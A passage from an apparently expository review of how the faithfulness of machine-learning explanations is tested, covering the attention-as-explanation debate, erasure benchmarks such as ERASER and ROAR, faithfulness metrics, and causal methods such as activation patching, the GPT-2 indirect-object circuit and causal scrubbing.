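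In a further, more damaging experiment, Serrano and Smith removed vectors one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. They repeated this with the vectors ordered by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. If attention weights ranked the vectors correctly by importance, no other order should change the prediction with fewer removals. For every network with an encoder, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

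The type of encoder also mattered. With recurrent encoders, the researchers often had to remove a large share of the vectors before the predicted class changed. They had to remove far fewer when the encoder combined only neighbouring words, and fewer still without an encoder, where attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agreed much better with gradients when the encoder handled each word separately. Recurrent encoders seem to spread the evidence across many positions, so a heat map drawn over the original words misplaces it.

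### The four tests of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) wrote the main reply to Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with gradients convincing and objected only to the experiments that altered the attention weights. They proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTMs trained for binary classification.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether each task needed attention at all. They fixed all attention weights to be equal, retrained the network and compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, shuffled weights unsurprisingly do too, so they dropped the two news tasks from the later tests.

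They also measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were quite stable on short film-review sentences. They varied widely on summaries of patients without diabetes, even though nobody had tried to change them, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients less remarkable.

For the third test, they trained a complete rival network. It had to match the predictions of the original network on every text while using different attention weights. Training minimized

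TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the rival, b is the original, and KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. A larger λ gives more reward for different attention. On long film reviews, one rival had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902, with an average JSD of 0.615. On diabetes, a similar difference in attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy it is to manipulate attention. They still accepted that rivals exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

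In the remaining test, they gave ready-made attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They reasoned that weights that mark the words that matter should help this network too.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
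| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original BiLSTM's weights worked better than equal weights on all four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. The rival's weights were worse than equal weights on both film-review tasks, and Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as a reason not to treat them as an equally good explanation. However, this test measures whether the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, not whether they are faithful to the network that produced them. If the rival's encoder has moved the evidence from "waste" to the position of "was", a high weight on "was" correctly describes the rival's calculation, even though the word "was" doesn't help a network that ignores context.

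### What the two sides disagreed about

Researchers disagreed over whether an alternative explanation refutes the original. Jain and Wallace held that if very different attention weights lead to the same output, nobody can say the original weights caused the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention scores provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". They added that a film review averages 179 words and a binary classifier produces a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same result. For example, if three positions have scores of −6, −4 and −2, putting all the weight on the middle one gives −4, and so does splitting it equally between the other two.

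The case of the loan applicant supports Wiegreffe and Pinter. Her postcode and her missed payments were each enough for a refusal, so two different explanations of the refusal are both true. Jain and Wallace had anticipated such cases and thought that a model should then highlight every valid explanation. The alternative weights show that a high weight on "waste" was not necessary for the output, but they don't show that the network produced the output without using that weight.

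The two sides also disagreed about whether researchers may change the attention weights without retraining the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the attention module and the rest of the network learn to work together, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the connection that made them look like an explanation. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so there may be no single network that would produce them all. They acknowledged that the attention module might be very unlikely to produce such weights.

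Neither method settles whether attention weights faithfully explain a network's predictions. Changing the weights by hand keeps the original network but puts it in a state it might never reach on its own. Retraining avoids this problem by creating a different network that produces its attention weights itself, but we may learn nothing about the original network from them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on the definition of explanation. If an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision, the existence of a second account does not count against it, and researchers should ask people to judge its plausibility, which Jain and Wallace had not done. If an explanation has to state how responsible each word was for the output, it is reasonable to require that there be only one explanation, or a few closely related ones.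 They saw value in Jain and Wallace's approach under this stricter definition.

### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to stop mixing up plausibility and faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. They argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case in this situation.

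They therefore advised researchers to say which property they are testing and to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches a model they don't understand, and if they did understand the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. They also advised against scoring explanations against human annotators' answers, which reflect how people think the task should be done, whereas a faithful explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes. Users performing better with an explanation is not evidence of faithfulness either, since the explanation may help them for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

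In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) based their title's conclusion on how well 180 people could judge an image classifier's reliability with the help of heat maps. They assumed that the heat maps were faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent definition of faithfulness in the literature, but they did find three assumptions behind the existing tests.

Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions, and that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model it explains. Forward simulation and comparisons with a stand-in model both test whether the decisions differ.

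The prediction assumption states that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Kindermans and colleagues relied on this assumption when they shifted every pixel by a constant and expected the saliency map to stay the same.

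Under the linearity assumption, some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. This implies that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Researchers rely on this assumption when they delete the highest-ranked words and expect the model's decision to change.

Jacovi and Goldberg linked Jain and Wallace to the prediction assumption, because Jain and Wallace offered different explanations for the same decision on a single text. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, because they compared whole networks that made nearly the same predictions.

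### Two programs that sort a list

Jacovi and Goldberg described these assumptions without fully endorsing them and left the question of their validity to later work. Two sorting programs show what is wrong with the model assumption. Both turn the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but they do it differently. One repeatedly moves the smallest remaining number to the end of a new list. The other splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results.

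The programs return the same result for every list, so under the model assumption, their reasoning is identical. But an accurate description of one is false of the other. To sort a million numbers, the first program needs about 500 billion comparisons and the second about 20 million. A method that described each program correctly would count as unfaithful, because it would give different explanations for two models with the same outputs. Describing both as "it finds the smallest number first" would not break this rule, although the description is false of the second program.

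The assumption holds in only one direction. Two copies of the same program return the same results, but the same results don't imply the same reasoning. The axiom of implementation invariance has the same weakness. The sorting programs also weaken the evidence from Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival networks. If a rival reaches the same predictions through a different calculation, a faithful method should give it different weights.

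The other two assumptions have similar exceptions. A program might sort whole numbers by counting how often each occurs and sort all other lists by merging. It would sort [3, 1, 2] and [3, 1, 2.1] by different methods, although the inputs and outputs are almost the same. The linearity assumption fails for the bank that refuses only people who live in one district and ask for more than 20,000 dollars, because neither fact contributes anything without the other.

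### Why counterexamples are not enough

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to refute methods, by finding a case in which an assumption failed and concluding that the method was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive because every method would eventually fail. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, so it will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs.

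They called for degrees of faithfulness instead, so that researchers could say when a method is faithful enough to be useful. They suggested measuring faithfulness for particular models and tasks, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. They also suggested measuring it for particular regions of the input space, or even single inputs, so that a user could trust some of a method's explanations without trusting all of them.

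Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact form of the measure as a challenge to the field. Researchers would still have to define what a graded score measures. If the score is based on the model assumption, a method could score highly by explaining the two sorting programs in the same way.

### Readable models and the burden of proof

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model can never be completely faithful unless it reproduces the whole model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

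An explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may still be misleading about how the model produces them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The formula depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so a formula can use race to approximate the scores of a model that never uses it directly.

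Rudin's alternative was to use models that people can read. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin proposed that for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid opaque models whenever a readable one performs equally well.

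A common objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin called this a myth for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of offences, but admitted that readable models can take more expertise and computation to build. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said that she and her collaborators had since proved that simple models perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy. Her examples were loan decisions, criminal risk and many healthcare problems. These results are little help to someone who has to explain a large language model already in use.

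Rudin's argument against separate explanations is also too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. A statement such as "this application would have been approved with a different postcode" leaves out most of the model but can still be true.

Jacovi and Goldberg replied that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example was attention, which researchers had considered inherently interpretable until the 2019 papers cast doubt on it. They wanted researchers to test such models in the same way as separate explanation methods. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) explain that the claim often fails because designers usually make only one part of a network readable. The weighted sum in an attention module is easy to understand, but the encoder that supplies its vectors is not. Jacovi and Goldberg's reply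 therefore applies to networks considered readable because of a single component, but not to the three-rule list, where a reader can follow the whole calculation.

### What became of the attention debate

By 2022 the debate had produced a large literature, which Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Is Attention Explanation?* In one of these studies, Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and other methods, and found that none of them agreed much with the others. The one result both sides had accepted, that attention agrees little with gradients, is therefore weak evidence against attention, because the gradients may be wrong.

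The answer also depended on the task. Vashishth and colleagues found that when a network classifies a single text, changing its attention weights makes little difference. In translation, or when a network compares two sentences, changing them seriously harms performance, and the weights agree better with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace had tested one task that compares sentences, but most of their experiments, and all of Wiegreffe and Pinter's, used single texts.

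Other researchers investigated why attention misleads. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, showed that the weights can carry information of their own. For instance, a network could learn to put most of its weight on a comma when a film review is positive and on a full stop when it is negative. The classifier could then predict the sentiment from which mark received the weight, and the heat map would highlight punctuation that has nothing to do with the film.

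Attention weights can also hide which words a network relies on. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues trained networks on data with a gender bias and penalized them for placing attention on words such as pronouns. The networks still relied on those words, but the words no longer stood out in the heat maps, and people who saw the maps wrongly believed the networks were unbiased.

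Several groups tried to improve attention as an explanation instead of abandoning it. Mohankumar and colleagues changed the training of recurrent encoders so that vectors at different positions would be less similar, and reported that the resulting attention weights were more faithful and more plausible. Others trained attention to match the words people had marked as important. This makes the heat maps more convincing and often improves accuracy, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standards, neither improvement is evidence of faithfulness.

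Later assessments are mostly cautious. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) says that attention weights can help diagnose a faulty model but are at most plausible explanations. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention weights do not necessarily show which words are important. They are hardly more optimistic about separate explanation methods, which researchers have repeatedly proposed and then debunked. They suggest, among other things, training a model on texts with missing words, so that researchers can later delete the words an explanation names without giving the model input unlike its training data.

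## Deleting words to test an explanation

If an explanation names the words that a prediction depends on, deleting them should change the prediction. Erasure tests are based on this idea. The tester removes the words in a rationale, or the highest-scoring words in a feature attribution, then runs the same model on the remaining text and measures how much its score for the original prediction falls. The tester can also do the reverse and keep only those words.

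### The ERASER benchmark

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two procedures into standard measures. Let s(x) be the probability that a model gives to the class it predicts for a text x. For a rationale R,

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name. A score of 0 means the model is as confident with only the rationale as with the whole text. A higher comprehensiveness score is better, because it means the model loses more confidence without the rationale. Either score is negative when the model becomes more confident after losing part of the text. Because a feature attribution scores words rather than selecting a fixed set, the benchmark tests the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results.

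The benchmark combined seven existing datasets. The tasks included judging film reviews, reading reports of clinical trials, checking factual claims and answering questions about a passage. The average text length in each dataset ranged from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words). In every dataset, people had marked the words or sentences that supported the correct answer. An explanation's agreement with these markings measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness.

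DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words, plus random scores. These are the results for film reviews:

| Source of the scores | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

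Attention agreed most with people on five of the seven datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. On the clinical trial reports, its comprehensiveness was no better than that of random scores. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six datasets, but this is less impressive because LIME, like the test, works by deleting words.

DeYoung and colleagues described the measurement of faithfulness as an open question and did not claim that their measures were the best ones.

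### One review, two verdicts

The two measures can disagree even when everyone knows how the model works. Suppose a toy classifier gives a review a score of 0.9 if it contains both "not" and "bad", or both "truly" and "fine", and 0.1 otherwise. A review with all four words scores 0.9.

| Rationale | Score with rationale alone | Score without rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
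| not, bad | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| not, truly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| not, bad, truly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Sufficiency favours {not, bad}, which is one of the classifier's two real reasons. Comprehensiveness favours {not, truly}, because removing one word from each pair disables both reasons, but anyone who took this as the explanation would wrongly expect the two words together to produce a high classifier score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that the two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. The three-word rationale gets the best possible score on both measures, yet it leaves out "fine", which matters exactly as much as "truly".

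Deleting one word at a time works even worse here. The score stays at 0.9 whichever word is missing, so a method that rates each word by the effect of removing it would give all four words zero.

Both measures are correct, because the result has two separate reasons, as with the loan applicant's postcode and missed payments. A researcher who reports only one measure has therefore, in effect, chosen to test only sufficiency or only necessity.

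### Inputs unlike the training data

The toy classifier has a rule for every set of words, but a trained network has learned only from complete reviews. Deleting words may therefore lower the network's score merely because the input is unfamiliar, which is the same objection Sundararajan and colleagues raised to altering pixels.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there. Lost information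 can account for only about 13 of the roughly 76 percentage points by which accuracy originally fell.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each removal, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy suggests a better attribution method, because the pixels it ranked highest were needed for the task.

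They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information, and used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

On photographs, the results were bad for the best-known methods. These are the accuracies of retrained networks on ImageNet after removal of the top-ranked 90% of pixels:

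| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with gradients | 11.09% |

Removing pixels at random did more damage than removing the pixels ranked highest by any of the three basic methods. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of several noisy copies of an image before averaging them, did far better. The basic methods failed partly because of how the experimenters turned maps into rankings. A pixel with a large negative score ranks last unless the scores are squared. After squaring, the three basic methods did slightly better than random.

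The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the removed features were uninformative. Suppose a bank's network relies on postcodes, and the applications also record the nearest branch. A network retrained without postcodes could use the branch instead and be just as accurate, so a correct explanation of the first network would seem to have failed the test. Hooker and colleagues suggested removing features in several stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once every copy of the information is gone.

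Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different problem. They processed finished attribution maps with operations that used neither the model nor the data, and so could not add information about the model. ROAR scores often improved anyway. They traced this to ROAR's bias towards blurry maps, which lead it to remove connected patches instead of scattered pixels. The bias may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that this method tended to remove whole objects while others removed pixels spread over the image.

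### Training a model on incomplete texts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disputed the original argument for retraining. They wrote that with a single trained model, there is no doubt about why its score fell. Someone removed words, and this model responds to their removal with a lower score. They considered a model that was familiar with shortened texts to be a different model, so asking how it would respond is a separate question.

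They still thought unfamiliar inputs were a problem, but for a different reason. Suppose researchers train a language model to label single words as positive or negative, then test an explanation by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in that training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the model's random starting weights and on settings its designer chose. The test score therefore depends on them too. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, so one that reflected those weights and settings would mislead them.

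The way words are removed also affects the model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways, including cutting them out, replacing them with a mask symbol and filling the gaps with another model's guesses. Accuracy often differed by more than ten percentage points between the best and worst methods. Researchers who remove components inside a network also have to choose how to remove them.

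To solve this, they added a second copy of each training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points.

Training models on shortened texts also changed the scores of explanations. In one comparison, Hase and colleagues tried many random rationales for each text and kept the one that scored best. On a set of yes/no questions, the selected rationales had an average comprehensiveness of 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for models trained on shortened texts. The researchers explained that when deleting words makes a text unfamiliar to a model, a search can more easily find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1. High scores on ordinary models may therefore partly measure how oddly those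 models react to text with missing words.

This simple random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, with the same compute limit. The researchers also designed a better search and recommended using it to produce explanations, as long as the model was trained on shortened texts. But any defect in the measure also affects explanations chosen for their scores. A search for the two-word rationale with the highest comprehensiveness would return {not, truly}, or another pair with one word from each reason. Training on shortened texts would not prevent this, because the toy classifier already handles every shortened text correctly.

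Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed the same approach further. They trained RoBERTa, a language model designed to fill in masked words, on batches in which half the texts were complete and the other half had a random share of their words masked, from none to all. This training did not reduce accuracy on complete texts in any of 16 datasets. They also compared the model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on similarly masked validation texts. A statistical test found no sign that the test texts were unfamiliar, except on a few datasets when every word was masked.

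Their erasure test masks the most important words, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats until none are left. An explanation method counts as faithful if masking the words it ranks as important lowers accuracy more than random masking does. Recalculating is useful when a text contains several reasons for the same answer. In the four-word review, "bad" stops mattering once "not" is masked, while "truly" and "fine" each become necessary.

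Most of the nine methods did better than random masking. The best were those that find important words by masking them. Madsen and colleagues expected this because the training had made masked text familiar to the model. But as with LIME, the methods' resemblance to the test probably also helped.

Unlike ROAR, this approach can test the same model that people will use, but only if its developers trained it this way. A bank that wants to explain a network it already runs would have to replace it first. Madsen and colleagues tested only models that fill in masked words. They left models that generate text one word at a time for later work.

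### Rationales that encode the answer

ERASER also included systems that produce their own rationales. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and picks some words, and a second, the predictor, answers after seeing only those words. DeYoung and colleagues treated such rationales as faithful by construction, because we know which words the predictor used. They therefore reported only how well the rationales agreed with people's markings.

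Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that this reasoning fails when the two networks train together. The selector can compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it could keep only "the" when a review is negative and only "a" when it is positive, and the predictor would learn the code. The rationale would be sufficient for the predictor but would not show why the system judged the review negative. Attention weights can carry hidden information in a similar way, as with the network that could put its attention on a comma or a full stop.

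They demonstrated this with handwritten digits. An existing method called L2X, limited to one pixel per image, classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. A single pixel gives very little evidence of which digit the image shows, but its position can serve as a code, with one position for each of the ten digits. Jethani and colleagues proved that systems penalized for selecting more features should be expected to learn such codes. If the input fully determines the answer and there is at least one feature for every possible answer, the best solution never selects more than one feature.

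The selector can also leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. The best guide to the risk of death may be a heart scan if troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector could use the troponin value to choose between the two images and pass only the chosen one to the predictor. The rationale would then omit troponin, even though it affected every case. In artificial data with such a feature, three jointly trained systems selected it only 24% to 62% of the time.

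Retraining does not expose the code, because the new network trains on the same selections and can learn it too. Jethani and colleagues instead trained an evaluator, EVAL-X, on images from which they had removed each pixel with probability one half. Since the removal was random, the choice of pixels carried no information about the digit. When given the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X had an accuracy of 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The team then built a selector whose predictor also learned from random selections. That system classified 93.8% of digits correctly, and EVAL-X classified 86.7% correctly when given its selections.

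EVAL-X is good at detecting codes, but it measures how much the selected pixels reveal about the correct answer. Hase and colleagues pointed out that a separate evaluator may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the model that does the task. A rationale could consist of highly informative words that the model ignored and still score well on EVAL-X.

### Testing the tests

By 2022 there were many erasure tests, and they often disagreed. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives the example of a film-review sentence with four competing explanations. LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency but first by another measure, the share of words that must be deleted to change the predicted class.

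They compared six measures by diagnosticity, their term for the probability that a measure rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so they paired explanations from established methods, such as LIME and integrated gradients, with random scores and assumed the established method's explanation was more faithful. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two kinds of network. The figures below are averages over the datasets for BERT, a widely used language model, and for a simpler convolutional network.

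| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity: does the score rise steadily as words are added in order of importance? | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation between a word's importance and the score without it | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words deleted before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Does deleting the top word change the class? | 8.1% | 10.5% |

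The last measure did so badly because deleting one word rarely changes the class, so most pairs tied. Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These also needed only 5 model runs per explanation, compared with an average of 87 for monotonicity and correlation.

Even the best measure rated random scores at least as faithful as the established method's scores in almost a quarter of the pairs. It is hard to say how bad this is, because the comparison assumes that established methods are more faithful than chance. ROAR had cast doubt on that assumption for gradients and integrated gradients, at least on images. If an established method were no better than random, a perfect measure would rate it higher only half the time and would look poor in this comparison. The comparison is also easy in one respect, since a measure that can distinguish random scores from an established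 method's may still be unable to show which of two reasonable explanations is more faithful.

Later researchers used diagnosticity to compare new measures. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposed soft versions of the two ERASER measures. Instead of deleting or keeping whole words, the soft versions remove part of each word's representation, with the amount depending on the word's importance. Average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, and the soft versions scored higher in 16 of 18 comparisons. But all four averages are well below the figures Chan and colleagues reported, so a measure's diagnosticity depends heavily on the experiment.

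*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the idea to explanations written in prose and uses edited models to obtain the pairs. Its example is a model that correctly answers "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, because it has stored that she is a singer. An explanation that mentions her singing is faithful, while one that names a different occupation or cites her album sales is not. Researchers who change the stored occupation themselves have a reason to consider one explanation more faithful than another without relying on an existing explanation method.

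## Circuits and the move to causal tests

Deleting words changes only a model's input. Two networks that give the same output for every input will respond identically to every deletion, even if they compute it as differently as the two sorting programs do. To tell the networks apart, researchers have to test the steps between input and output.

### From inputs to components

The subfield of mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct those steps. Its most ambitious aim, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), is to specify a network's entire computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe the goal as a simpler algorithm that people can follow and that is true of the network. Researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, which is an advantage over those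 who study brains or the weather.

An early standard for success was still based only on behaviour. In an online discussion of a 2019 essay, Gabriel Goh, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, suggested a working definition based on an interpretable network that could be a "drop-in replacement" for the original "with no impact on final accuracy". He thought faithfulness lay on a spectrum, but he did not want approximations. However, a replacement could meet his standard while using a different algorithm from the original, or even while making mistakes on different inputs.

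### How activation patching works

Activation patching tests a component by giving it the value it would have had on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
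3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If copying a component's activation from one run into another changes the model's answer about where a landmark is, the component probably helps the model recall that location. The network does compute the patched value for some input, but the mixture of the two runs may never occur in ordinary use.

Researchers also use ablation to remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input, as patching does.

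### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of these methods is an analysis of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how the model predicts the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct word is "Mary", the indirect object.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input.

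A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next word. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched only the direct route from each head to the output to find the heads that mattered most, then looked for the heads that influenced those. Their circuit has 26 heads, and its main parts follow a simple algorithm. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads pass this on to the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Other heads help detect the repetition, and a few "negative" name movers lower the score of the correct name.

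When the researchers knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over the same function. Removing only the name movers would therefore have suggested that they hardly mattered.

To evaluate the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) the value for the whole model. They proposed three criteria:

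faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small

circuit completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit

minimality: |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for every head v, for at least one K

The symbol ∖ means "without". Faithfulness here has a narrower meaning than usual, closer to sufficiency, because it compares only average performance. Circuit completeness is needed because a model may contain two identical circuits and succeed if either one works. One circuit alone is then enough to match the model, just as the loan applicant's postcode was enough for a refusal. But if K is that whole circuit, removing K leaves nothing of the explanation, while the model still succeeds using the other circuit. Minimality also relies on removing heads, but to show that a particular head belongs in the circuit, since a redundant head may matter only after the others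 that do its job are gone.

The faithfulness difference was 0.46, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. Every head also changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K. In the completeness tests, random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst subset found a difference of 3.09. This is 87% of the original logit difference, and here a higher percentage means a less complete circuit.

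A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness difference of only 0.1. It matched the model more closely than the fuller circuit did, but it was much easier to prove incomplete. The fuller circuit also has gaps, because the researchers left the MLPs intact throughout, and the model could not do the task when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating the correct name should make it choose the wrong one more often. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Repeating "John" instead gave a rate of 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

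### Causal scrubbing

A list of attention heads does not show what information each one carries. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests claims about this information. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and states which part of the network carries out each step. The method then replaces activations wherever doing so should be harmless if the claim is true.

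Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, unit D combines the results, and unit C is irrelevant. If so, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input.

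The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that the hypothesis calls important, it randomly picks another input on which the corresponding step of the simple algorithm has the same result. It then computes that part's activation by applying the same procedure to everything that feeds into it. Parts that the hypothesis calls unimportant receive values from a random input. The researchers average the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, over many such runs and report how much of the model's performance survives:

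loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random) × 100%

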